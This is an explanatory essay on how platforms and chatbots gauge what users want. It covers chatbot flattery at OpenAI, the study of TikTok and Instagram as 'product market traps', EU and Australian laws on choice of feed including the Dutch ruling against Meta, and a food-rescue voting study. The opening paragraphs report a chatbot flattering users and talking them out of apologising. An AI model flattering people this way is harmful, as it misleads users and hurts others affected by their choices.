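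These users mostly asked for warmth and a familiar companion rather than flattery. Telling them they didn't really want this would mean claiming to know their real selves, which Berlin warned against. OpenAI has a stronger justification in the harm some people suffered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Most of this happened over the spring and summer of 2025, well beyond the few days of the April update, and OpenAI says it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises. The company estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The experiments supply another reason, which doesn't depend on knowing anyone's real self. When a chatbot talks a user out of apologising, somebody else goes without the apology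 and has no way to rate the chatbot's response.

Whether OpenAI could have kept the warmth and dropped the flattery is partly an empirical question. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and flattery separately, and a friendly tone made no difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. That suggests a chatbot can be kind to users and still tell them they are wrong. But Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three of their chatbots the same instructions about tone, and people still felt best understood by the one that agreed with them. At least some of GPT-4o's admirers may have found it warm because it agreed with them.

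OpenAI has since let users choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This respects people who want a blunter assistant, and the company no longer has to find one manner for a billion people. It does less to reduce flattery, because if the choices in Ibrahim and colleagues' study are a guide, about half of users would pick the version that agrees with them. OpenAI can also still limit the options, since it promised users control only where that is "safe and feasible". However, it said in April 2025 that it was exploring ways to let the public help set the defaults.

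## TikTok and Instagram users who would prefer that nobody used them

Thumbs-up ratings, value sliders and surveys about posts concern a person's own use of a service. People may also care whether other people use it. A student might open TikTok every day, refuse to give it up while friends are on it, and still prefer a university where nobody used it.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) use the term "product market trap" for a situation in which people choose to use a product they wish did not exist. To find out how common this is, they asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to stop using TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in December 2025.

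### Three prices for four weeks

College Pulse, a company that runs online studies with students, recruited the participants in the summer of 2023. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or repeatedly disagreed with the prices their own answers implied. That left 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram. Their average age was 21, and about two-thirds were women.

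People who are asked to name a price have a reason to bluff, so the researchers used a procedure that makes bluffing pointless. A computer draws an offer at random, and the student answers yes-or-no questions that narrow the lowest payment they would accept to a $20 range, within a limit of $200. If the offer is higher than the student's price, the student leaves the app and receives the full offer, and if it is lower, there is no deal. A student who would accept $50 but holds out for $80 can't raise the payment, and loses a good deal whenever the offer falls between the two. The researchers also said they would check profiles and screenshots to confirm that people had left.

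Users put a price on leaving the app in three situations. In the first, they left alone. In the second, they left after the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to leave too, in exchange for pay. In the third, they decided whether all participating students, themselves included, would leave, and the researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for leaving. In this situation the price could be negative, which meant the student would give up money to get everyone off the app.

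| Users' answers | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to leave when others are asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment needed for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 |
| Would have everyone leave, with no payment to themselves | 60% | 46% |
| Would prefer to live in a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

Most economists who estimate the value of social media ask only the first question, and would conclude that both apps do their users a lot of good. But answers to the third question show that the average user would pay to have nobody use them.

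Non-users felt more strongly, and on average would give up $65 to have other students leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram, though the second figure comes from only 25 people. Companies can't learn this from behaviour data, because people who don't use an app leave no clicks or ratings on it.

### A trap in four numbers

The averages for TikTok show how the trap works. For a student whose prices match these averages, if a university where nobody uses TikTok is worth $0, being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Leaving alone is worth −$79, which is $55 less. Staying on after everyone else has left is worth $39.

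| | Others stay | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Student stays** | −$24 | +$39 |
| **Student leaves** | −$79 | $0 |

The student does better by staying on TikTok whether the others stay (by $55) or leave (by $39). If every student is in this position, they all stay and get −$24 each, although they would each get $0 if they all left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here because TikTok makes life worse for people who don't use it, who miss, for instance, the jokes, news and plans that their friends share.

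The table is simplified, because real students differed widely. They also had reason to expect that some other students would refuse to leave, so the right-hand column doesn't really describe TikTok with no users.

### What a perfect record of behaviour would miss

Suppose TikTok could predict this student's behaviour perfectly. It would predict that the student will open the app tomorrow. If it also asked, at a calm moment, whether the student would like to give up TikTok, the student would think carefully and say no, because leaving while others stay costs the student $55. The prediction and the answer are both accurate, but neither shows that the student would prefer that nobody used the app. The two-selves model of feeds does not capture this preference either, because it compares a visit with time away from the app and takes the value of that time as given.

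Someone could discover that a student wishes nobody used an app by asking about everybody's use, but no setting in the student's own account could make other people leave. The student could fill their feed with posts that express caring and tolerance and still be on an app they wish their friends would quit.

A company that tests its changes by their effect on use may even deepen the trap. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that a company can raise demand by making it more unpleasant not to use its product, as when TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts. If such a feature made it $10 worse for the student in the table to be the only one to leave, the payment needed to leave would rise from $55 to $65. TikTok would then be more valuable by the usual measure, although nobody enjoyed it more.

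### A different problem from weak self-control

Before this study, economists who doubted that using a product shows that people benefit from it had mostly studied self-control. The best-known work is *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), which reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Most participants set limits on their own phone use when offered the chance. The researchers also paid some people to use social media less for a while, and these people still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. *Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

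A timer can help people with weak self-control, because they act against their own plans. The student in the table has no such conflict, so a timer would only bring them closer to leaving alone, which is worth −$79 to them. Bursztyn and colleagues show that people can fall into the trap even if they have perfect self-control and foresee everything correctly.

The prices also suggest that self-control isn't the main explanation. The first and third questions both remove the temptation by taking the app away from the student for four weeks, and they differ mainly in whether other students stay. Yet the average TikTok user wanted $55 in the first case and would have paid $24 in the third.

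In practice the two problems overlap. When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it, the most common reason was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent gave for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok. But 33 per cent of the TikTok users mentioned addiction, compared with 11 per cent for Instagram. Asked to rank three outcomes, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 29 per cent of Instagram users preferred "only I deactivate" to everyone leaving or nobody leaving. These users could already deactivate on their own, so if they meant what they said, a problem with willpower or habit keeps them on the app, rather than their friends.

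Another set of answers fits the theory less well than the paper's summary suggests. When asked how they would feel if they were the only one to leave Instagram, 38 per cent of the users who preferred a world without it feared missing out. But 35 per cent said they would be indifferent, and 18 per cent thought leaving would do them good. Among users who wanted Instagram to exist, slightly more (41 per cent) feared missing out.

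### How firm are the figures?

The result for TikTok is much more certain than the one for Instagram. Users' answers varied so much that the margin of error around Instagram's −$6 runs from about −$20 to +$7, so the true average could well be positive. TikTok's margin runs from about −$34 to −$14. Bursztyn and colleagues' first version (2023) gave slightly more negative estimates, −$28 for TikTok and −$10 for Instagram.

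The result depends heavily on the wording of the question. Users would have voted to remove TikTok and keep Instagram if the choice was four weeks without the app at their university, but the reverse if it was a world without the app. The second question was hypothetical and covered the whole world permanently, so the answers need not match exactly. Users may like the idea of a month's break from TikTok but not of losing it for good. Still, it is awkward that the two measures disagree about which app traps more of its users.

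Students also had to believe that everyone might leave. The researchers said they would carry out the joint exit at a university if they recruited two-thirds of its students. On average, College Pulse had signed up 7 per cent of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample, and no joint exit took place. The 2023 version describes participants as "truthfully told" about the plan, while the later one says the approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of a joint exit at 45 per cent on average. Those who thought it more likely were no keener to keep the app, which is some reassurance that disbelief did not skew the answers.

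To check whether the method makes any product look bad, the researchers put the same questions to 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps. On average, these users wanted $49 to give up the apps if others kept them and $17 if everyone gave them up. Only 5 per cent preferred a world without them. So the collective question doesn't always produce a negative answer, but it still lowered the average by $32, even though few people use maps for fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest this is because some students dislike big technology companies or dislike seeing other people on their phones.

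If those motives lowered the answers about social media by the same $32, the averages without them would be about +$26 for Instagram and +$8 for TikTok. Many users would still be in a trap, but the average user would not. A dislike of everyone staring at phones is a genuine preference about other people's behaviour, so there is a case for counting it, but it isn't evidence that people use TikTok because they fear being left out.

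It is also unclear how far the results apply to other people. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a study that might require them to leave the platform. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those in the final sample. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent, which is still a large share of users. Older adults may also care less about missing out, according to the 2026 policy paper.

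### Evidence from larger groups and a real ban

*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 20,000 users of four platforms, in samples meant to represent American internet users. The average Instagram user wanted $91 to give it up for a month, almost twice the students' figure, and the paper estimates that Instagram benefits Americans by about $152 billion a year. But the survey asked users only about leaving by themselves. The average student in the TikTok study showed a benefit of $55 when asked about leaving that way, but a loss of $24 when asked about leaving collectively, so the $152 billion estimate can't show whether Americans are better off with Instagram than without it.

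Aral and colleagues raise a fair criticism of all such experiments, including their own. People who value an app very highly may not believe researchers would ever pay them enough, and may not answer carefully.

In January 2025 a law was about to ban TikTok, so its American users could fully believe that everyone would leave at once. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 of them, aged 18 to 27, to put a price on one other app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat). Many valued it differently depending on whether they alone had left TikTok or the ban had removed everyone. For Instagram, the share who valued it more under a ban exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points. This supports the idea that an app's value depends on which apps other people use. The paper doesn't report whether users would have welcomed the ban, so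 it doesn't replicate the trap.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that leaving together would bring the relief people imagine. More than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they saved, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier studies, in which people left the apps individually, they moved only 9 to 41 per cent of the saved time to other apps. The Chicago study had no control group, so something else may explain part of the increase. But if everyone left TikTok, students may all move to another app, such as Snapchat, and stay there for the same fear of being left out.

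### Deciding for everyone

A student can want everybody off TikTok without claiming to know what other students really want. When the researchers asked users how they would feel about being the only one to leave, fewer than 1 per cent of the answers mentioned the good of other people. These students want others to quit because they themselves would benefit, so their preference isn't paternalistic, but the others may still object. Forty per cent of TikTok users and 54 per cent of Instagram users chose to keep the app for everyone. The researchers promised to compensate such people, but a government that closed an app probably wouldn't.

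Bursztyn and colleagues consider a complete shutdown "unrealistic and likely undesirable" for this reason. They prefer rules against features that punish non-users, different default settings for notifications, and perhaps a moderate tax. They also favour voluntary breaks that groups take together. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in such breaks, including Leonardo Bursztyn, who founded and runs Nomo, a company that organises them. A voluntary break lets people stay on the app if they want to, but those who join it still have a reason to return after their friends have left. Returning at that point was worth $39 to the average TikTok user in the study.

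## Laws that give users a choice of feed in the Netherlands and Australia

Students who wish nobody used TikTok can't bring that about by leaving one at a time, but a legislature can change an app for everybody at once. The European Union and Australia have both passed laws that give each user access to a different feed. Neither has banned the recommended feed for adults, so each user decides whether to switch.

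Officials therefore don't have to decide what people really want, but they still have to decide where the choice appears on the screen, how long it lasts and which feed people get if they never choose.

### What the European rules require

Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, bear on the choice of feed.

Article 38 applies to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a newest-first list or a list of what is most popular among all users. Profiling means using data about a person to predict things about them, for example what they will click on.

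Article 27 applies to smaller platforms too, and requires them to explain the main criteria by which they rank. If a platform offers more than one way of ranking, Article 27(3) requires a control that lets users choose between them and change their choice at any time. Users must be able to reach this control directly and easily from the part of the app where the ranking happens.

Article 25 forbids what designers call dark patterns, which are screens that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise make it hard for them to decide freely. One example is a subscription that takes one click to start and ten to cancel.

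None of these articles sets a default feed, so a platform may start everyone on the recommended feed as long as users can get to the alternative.

### A setting that didn't last

Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, thought that Meta had made them nearly useless. Fabbri sets out its complaint in *Ineffective by design*. The option was hard to find, and users could not make their choice permanent. Both apps returned to the recommended feed whenever the user reopened them or moved to another section. Users who switched got a different interface that lacked some essential functions.

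In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained about Meta to the Irish regulator, according to Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*. Talks with Meta failed, and in September Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam, using a fast procedure in which a judge gives a provisional ruling. It wanted Meta to make changes before the Dutch parliamentary elections of 29 October.

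The District Court ruled in its favour on 2 October 2025. The judge treated the freedom to choose a recommender as part of the freedom to gather information, which democratic elections depend on. Someone who picks a feed without profiling does so deliberately, and Meta had no grounds for treating a tap on another section of the app as a deliberate decision to undo that choice. Having to choose again every time "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy".

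Article 27(3) doesn't specify how long a choice must last, so the judge had to infer it. The inference seems sound, because a right to select a "preferred option" would be of little use if the selection expired when the user put the phone away.

Accounts differ on which articles of the DSA Meta breached. Fabbri lists Articles 27(3) and 38. Golunova lists Article 27, because the controls were hard to reach, and Article 25, because resetting users' choice of feed was a dark pattern. Article 27(3) is the only breach in both accounts. But Fabbri also quotes the judge as calling it "contrary to Article 25 of the DSA" to make users choose repeatedly, and at odds with the purpose of Articles 27(3) and 38, so Article 25 was part of the reasoning even though Fabbri doesn't list it as a breach. The difference could matter in later cases, because Article 25 covers manipulative screens of every kind,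 while the other two articles concern only recommenders.

### Penalties, delays and an appeal

The judge ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices in place and to make the option directly accessible on Facebook's home page, in the Reels sections of both apps and on Instagram's home page for Android phones. Golunova describes the access requirement as a recommendation, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment (2026) lists both as orders with the same penalty. Meta had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply fully, up to €5 million.

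Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months, and that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri takes these two arguments together as a sign that Meta never intended to comply. That goes rather far, since lawyers often make inconsistent arguments in the hope that one succeeds. But Meta's estimate was too long, since it made the changes in just over three months.

On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so the old feeds were still in place when the Dutch voted. Meta introduced the new controls on 6 January 2026, but because of bugs about 4 per cent of users would not see them until mid-March.

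Before the appeal hearing, Meta dropped its objections to the finding that Facebook and Instagram had broken the law, though it still disagrees and says it will contest the finding in full proceedings. The judgment of 10 March 2026 therefore deals mostly with urgency and money. Meta argued that the matter stopped being urgent once the election was over. The judges answered that a continuing violation of people's freedom to gather information is urgent by its nature.

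The judges also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judges were concerned about how soon Meta would reach the old limit of €5 million, which would take 50 days at €100,000 a day. If the missing 4 per cent of users meant that Meta had not complied fully, it would have reached that limit on 19 February, and further delay would have cost it nothing. The judgment doesn't decide whether Meta owes anything for that period. Even the new limit is small for a company that agreed in 2026 to pay US$18 billion to settle American states' claims that its apps harmed children.

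Bits of Freedom lost on two points of design. It had argued that Instagram users wouldn't understand that the small "v" next to "For you" opens the other feeds, but the judges thought it plausible that users would recognise this common sign for a drop-down menu. They also left aside the complaint about missing functions, because Bits of Freedom had attached no specific demand to it. This leaves a gap, because Meta can respect a user's choice of feed indefinitely and still make that feed worse to use.

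In May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reassess the facts. The case was still pending when Fabbri wrote. A win for Meta could give Dutch users the same feeds as other EU users. For now, the new controls depend on a single judge's reading of Article 27(3) in provisional proceedings.

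Meta has also argued that the European Commission and other regulators should decide such matters instead of national courts. The argument has some merit, because people in Maastricht now have a different Instagram from people across the border in Liège under the same European law. However, the Act also allows private parties to go to court, and the Commission had published no guidance on how these controls should work.

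### A question for every Australian

In Australia, the choice of feed is part of a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care, which makes online services, including games and chatbots, find and reduce foreseeable risks to their users. The government calls the choice "My Feed, My Way". According to the Prime Minister of Australia's September 2026 press release, *My feed, My Way*, social media platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow as their default feed. The choice is for people over 16, because Australia already bars younger children from having accounts.

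The draft law published that day, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), was much less specific. It would allow the communications minister to require specified services to provide "specified user empowerment tools", which let users manage how a service's features work, for example by controlling what kind of content it recommends. The draft did not mention a notification or a pair of feeds. The minister would need advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, on several kinds of rules, but not on rules about user tools.

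The lower house passed the bill in October with 23 amendments. Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, as reported in ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

Early reports describe the Australian law differently. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that platforms must give users the option to turn off algorithms. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) describes a switch that platforms must offer and keep easy to find. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the vote gave the minister power to decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls work, and the government was still consulting on those rules. These accounts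 are compatible if the law creates the duty and the rules set out its details. Until the rules are published, nobody can know how the prompt will be worded or what will happen to users who dismiss it.

The duty takes effect after a 12-month transition. The maximum penalty for breaching it is A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of A$100 billion could therefore face a penalty of up to A$5 billion, although a court would set the amount. In the September draft, failing to provide a required tool was a breach of the duty. If that provision is in the final law, a platform that kept resetting its users' feeds would risk a far larger penalty in Australia than Meta does in the Netherlands.

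Australians can also sue platforms that breach the duty, but lawyers quoted by So describe this as a way to claim compensation for harm, which may be hard to prove for a person whose feed keeps resetting. Bits of Freedom only had to show that Meta was interfering with users' freedom to gather information, not that anyone had suffered damage.

### The argument over the default

Teach Us Consent, an organisation founded by Chanel Contos, began "Fix Our Feeds", the campaign behind the Australian plan, in 2025 out of concern about harmful and misogynistic content. In an open letter that December, it asked the government to go further than a question to users and make recommendations opt-in, so that people would get them only if they asked. Feeds would start with followed accounts, newest first, and "discover" pages would show what was broadly popular. More than 15,000 Australians signed up in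 support, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026).

The Australian Greens, a minor party, introduced a bill to give users a choice of feed in April 2026. Their statement, *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails* (2026), promises both an "opt-in user choice" and the power to switch the algorithmic feed off. These designs have different defaults, because only an opt-in rule keeps the algorithmic feed off until the user chooses it.

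The government refused to make the recommended feed opt-in. Asked why at the launch, the communications minister, Anika Wells, called the plan "optimal through the middle" and a "neutral choice", according to the Australian Government's transcript. Wells expected many people to choose the algorithm because it entertains them or shows them small businesses nearby. Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that the draft fell short of what safety advocates and the Greens had asked for on the opt-in question.

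In November the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and reportedly conceded higher penalties, the right to sue and an external complaints body. None of the reports mentions an opt-in default. Teach Us Consent still considers the law consistent with its approach and is now campaigning in Britain. That reading is generous but reasonable if users get the recommended feed only after asking for it. If users who ignore the notification keep the recommended feed, Australia will have an opt-out system that reminds users they have a choice.

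The conservative opposition objected to the whole law. Its leader, Angus Taylor, called it a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to remove lawful speech. These objections mainly concern the minister's power to declare new kinds of harm. They are weak objections to the choice of feed, which removes no posts and lets users keep their current feed.

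Two of the complaints in the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* concern feeds. The first, that the draft didn't guarantee the choice ministers were promising, was accurate and is an argument for a more specific law. The second was that small businesses rely on recommendations to find customers. A new bakery has no followers, so it can't reach anyone whose feed contains only followed accounts. Any law that gives users this choice will therefore put some people who want their attention at a disadvantage.

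### An option that lasts, or a question everyone must answer

The Dutch order helps people who already want a different feed, because they can find the setting and the platform keeps their choice. Someone who never looks for the setting remains on the recommended feed. The Australian question is meant to reach people who have never thought about which feed they want.

Defaults matter because changing a setting takes effort, people put it off, and many assume the default was chosen for a good reason. Meta's experience with hidden like counts showed how large the effect can be. Requiring people to choose removes much of it. In a 2009 study of American company pensions, Carroll and others found that the share of new employees who joined was 28 percentage points higher when they had to answer yes or no than when they had to sign up on their own initiative. Presumably many of those who didn't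 sign up on their own had wanted a pension but hadn't got round to it.

Lisa Harrison of Flinders University, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, cites a 2025 survey of 6,217 people in six countries. One in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could, and a quarter didn't know. The remaining 55 per cent or so would presumably keep them.

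Suppose 100 people with these views join an app. Of those who know what they want, 60 per cent will change a setting they dislike. The 25 people with no view leave the setting alone, but if they have to choose, 10 of them pick the following feed. Apart from the survey's percentages, these figures are invented.

| Design | End up on the following feed | Stuck with a feed they don't want |
|---|---|---|
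| Recommended feed by default, with a lasting switch | 12 | 8 |
| Everyone must answer a question | 30 | 0 |
| Following feed by default, recommendations on request | 67 | 22 |

The number of people who use the following feed ranges from 12 to 67 depending on how the choice is offered, even though the people and their wishes are the same. The opt-in default, which campaigners present as a way to give people control, leaves the most people with a feed they don't want, because more people want recommendations than want to avoid them. If stated preferences are the standard, asking users which feed they want works best, and Wells has a good case.

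Campaigners can reply that their argument is mainly about harm. Amelie Burgess of Adelaide University warns that the people most vulnerable to harmful recommendations may be the least likely to notice what is happening or to change their settings. A safe default would protect them even if they noticed nothing. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney thinks that without such a default, the law still shifts responsibility for harms onto individuals. Both points are fair, but they justify the opt-in default as protection. People who defend it that way should accept that it overrides some users' wishes, at least until those users change the setting.

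The table also doesn't account for attempts to influence the user's answer. Platforms earn more from people on the recommended feed, so they have reason to make that button bigger or to ask when the user is in a hurry. Harrison argues that the wording, timing and design of the notification will determine whether the choice is real, and that these details belong in the legislation. In the EU, a court can apply Article 25 to a slanted question. Australia's rules could include a similar safeguard, such as requiring the regulator to test the wording on users before platforms send it.

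Asking users which feed they want is also of little use if the app doesn't save their answer. The Australian government seems to recognise this. Its press release says platforms must respect the choice, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a "genuine and enduring" one. Ministers were vaguer about stripped-back apps, the problem that Bits of Freedom failed to get before the judges. At the launch, a journalist pointed out that platforms in Europe give such an app to people who refuse the algorithm, and asked what would prevent the same thing in Australia. Wells replied that they should work through the draft, and mentioned cooperation with other governments.

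### What a following feed leaves open

A user who picks a following feed chooses whose posts to see, but not their order. Rintoul writes that Australians will be able to get posts in chronological order, but the government doesn't promise this in its press release. GeekRadar points out that the choice also doesn't determine what data the app collects.

In effect, the EU distinguishes feeds by whether their ranking uses a profile of the user, while the alternative that Australian officials have described depends on whose posts are in the feed.

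| Feed | Free of profiling | Only accounts the user follows |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Yes | Yes |
| Followed accounts, ranked by what this user is likely to reply to | No | Yes |
| Posts that are most popular with everyone | Yes | No |
| Ordinary recommended feed | No | No |

The feed in the second row could be a large loophole. Epstein and colleagues found that X promoted values its users ranked low, even though the study looked only at posts from accounts those users followed. An Australian could choose a feed of followed accounts to avoid the algorithm and still find a quarrelsome friend's posts always ranked first.

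The September draft wouldn't have closed this gap. It defined a "recommender feature" as one that selects material using any information associated with the user's account. Taken literally, that includes a newest-first feed of posts from followed accounts, because the list of accounts a user follows is associated with their account. Since the definition covers both feeds, the minister's rules will have to distinguish between them.

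The European test also has a gap, because a feed of the most popular posts uses no profile but could still be full of provocation if popularity is measured by replies. Ruling out ranking by engagement would require an explicit ban, and neither legislature has passed one.

A choice between two feeds is crude. Agata Stepnik of the University of Sydney notes that some people would like a limited amount of recommended content mixed in with posts from accounts they follow. Meta's voluntary topic controls allow finer adjustments, but Meta can withdraw them at any time.

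### What happens when people switch

Harrison writes that in Europe, where platforms have had to offer the choice since 2023, the alternative feeds are hard to find and people who try them drift back. Jean Burgess of Queensland University of Technology also expects most users to return to the algorithm. Neither gives a figure. Until January 2026, Facebook and Instagram automatically returned users to the recommended feed, and they may still do so outside the Netherlands, so European records of users going back would reflect the apps' behaviour as well as the users' wishes. The Commission evidently lacked good data too, since in August 2025 it was looking for a contractor to find out, among other things, how often people switch.

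Experiments give better evidence of what a different feed does, though not of who would choose it. In the autumn of 2020, Guess and others, working with Meta, moved some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to newest-first feeds for three months. Those users spent substantially less time on the apps and were less active on them. On both apps they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their political attitudes and knowledge didn't change significantly.

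Newest-first order therefore does not guarantee a more reliable feed. Facebook's ranking algorithm had been demoting some dubious sources as well as promoting provocative posts, and switching it off removed both effects. However, in the autumn of 2020 Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which probably made its recommended feed more reliable than usual.

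The drop in time spent is harder to interpret, because people may have been bored or may have stopped when they had seen enough. In the 2023 Twitter audit, users said they wanted the posts in their recommended feed only slightly more often than those in a newest-first feed, which suggests that they would have lost very little satisfaction by switching.

An experiment on X has since produced a different result. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues assigned American users to either the newest-first feed or the recommended feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the newest-first feed to the recommended one became more active, and their views shifted in a conservative direction on some questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, probably because the recommended feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whom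 they kept following after they left it.

Years of recommendations may have shaped which accounts a person follows, which is a problem for laws that treat the following feed as the user's own choice. Someone who switches to that feed today may still see much of what was in their old one. This effect should be smaller for people who have just joined, so it makes sense for Australia to ask new users as well as existing ones. But new users follow hardly anyone, so they will be choosing between a full feed and an almost empty one.

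In all of these experiments, researchers decided who got which feed. This let them separate the effect of the feed from the sort of person who prefers it, but the results don't show what will happen to people who switch because they want to. An average over everyone may hide large benefits for the one in five who say they would switch. Megan Lim of the Burnet Institute, a medical research centre, wants researchers to test whether people understand the new option, whether they use it, and whether it reduces their exposure to harm. Australia could find out fairly cheaply if platforms introduced the notification to randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart.

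### When a regulator judges the feed itself

At the Australian launch, a journalist asked whether people already addicted to their feeds were likely to stop doomscrolling. Albanese replied, "If people want to doom scroll as you call it, that's fine." The European Commission has taken a different view.

In July 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings against Meta about addictive design. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case, and a company can respond to them before the Commission reaches a decision. According to the passages Fabbri quotes, the Commission thinks Meta didn't adequately assess the risks its design poses to users' physical and mental well-being. It says features such as "highly personalised recommendations" feed the urge to keep scrolling, put the brain on "autopilot" and contribute to compulsive use.

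The Amsterdam judge considered whether Meta respected the choices people made. The Commission is examining whether the recommended feed is safe for people who never choose another one, and even for those who would pick it if asked. If the Commission wins, Meta may have to change the feed for both groups.

This is partly paternalism, and the Commission could defend it in two ways. It could say that scrolling on autopilot isn't really a choice, so interrupting it overrides nobody. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of how much social media use comes from weak self-control partly supports this. But by the same estimate, more than two-thirds of use has other causes, and the Commission can't tell which minutes come from weak self-control. It could instead say openly that the feed damages some people's health and that preventing this is worth some inconvenience to the others. The second defence is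 better because Meta can ask for the medical evidence and dispute it.

The legal charge, as Fabbri quotes it, is that Meta assessed the risks badly. This is also a narrower claim than a finding that the feed harms people. A company could correct that fault with a better report and a few warnings, and leave most of its ranking unchanged.

Australia's legislators were also willing to judge feeds used by children. The September draft listed recommendations, endless scrolling, view and follower counts, and disappearing posts as features "taken to have negative behavioural impacts". Social media services would have to disable them for anyone under 16. Regulators would not need to prove harm in a particular case, and children could not opt back in. Most people accept such rules for children, who are still learning to judge these things for themselves. But the draft drew a sharp line at 16, when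 the law would stop presuming the same endless feed harmful and treat it as one of two neutral options.

The Commission has not described an acceptable feed. Fabbri suspects it prefers to wait for platforms to redesign their feeds, because companies could easily challenge a detailed model on technical grounds. If so, the Commission could rule that Instagram is too hard to stop using, but Meta's staff would still decide which predictions to give less weight.

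## Setting priorities by vote: a food-donation service and public input on chatbots

Letting people choose their own feed works because two people can use the same app in different ways. Other decisions can't be divided up. A carload of surplus bread goes to one charity, and a chatbot needs a default manner for people who never change its settings. For the people affected to make these decisions, somebody has to combine their views into one answer.

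*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long attempt to set priorities by vote at 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens call the non-profit when they have food about to expire. A staff dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day one dispatcher handled over 100 donations. Twenty per cent of recipients ended up with 70 per cent of the food, though nobody had planned this. Dispatchers often chose whoever was convenient or whoever they remembered from last time. A program trained to copy their past choices would have reproduced the same pattern.

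Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but because donors are often in wealthier areas, it tends to keep the food where people need it least. The staff wanted a fairer distribution but were unsure how much extra driving it was worth.

### A stand-in for each participant

Nobody can vote on 100 donations a day, so the researchers built a model of each participant's priorities that could vote in their place. They chose the factors that people had mentioned most in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. These included travel time, the number of people a recipient serves, the poverty and income of the recipient's neighbourhood, and how recently it had received food. Each participant then went through four steps.

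1. They compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get the donation. One might be ten minutes away and have received food last week, while the other is forty minutes away in a poorer district and has had nothing for two months.
2. A program looked for the weights that best explained their choices. It scored recipients with the same kind of weighted sum that feeds use for posts, with an allowance for people answering inconsistently.
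3. They wrote a scoring rule of their own, giving points for each factor, and adjusted it after trying it on a few pairs.
4. They answered 50 new comparisons, which showed how well each model predicted their choices. The researchers then presented both models without labels, went through the cases where they disagreed, and asked which one represented the participant better.

Fifteen people completed all four steps. Ten chose the model trained on their comparisons and five chose the rule they had written themselves. *WeBuildAI* reports full results for 14 people. On average, the trained models predicted 83 per cent of their new answers and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. The trained models' accuracy ranged from 94 per cent for one person to 56 per cent for another, barely better than chance.

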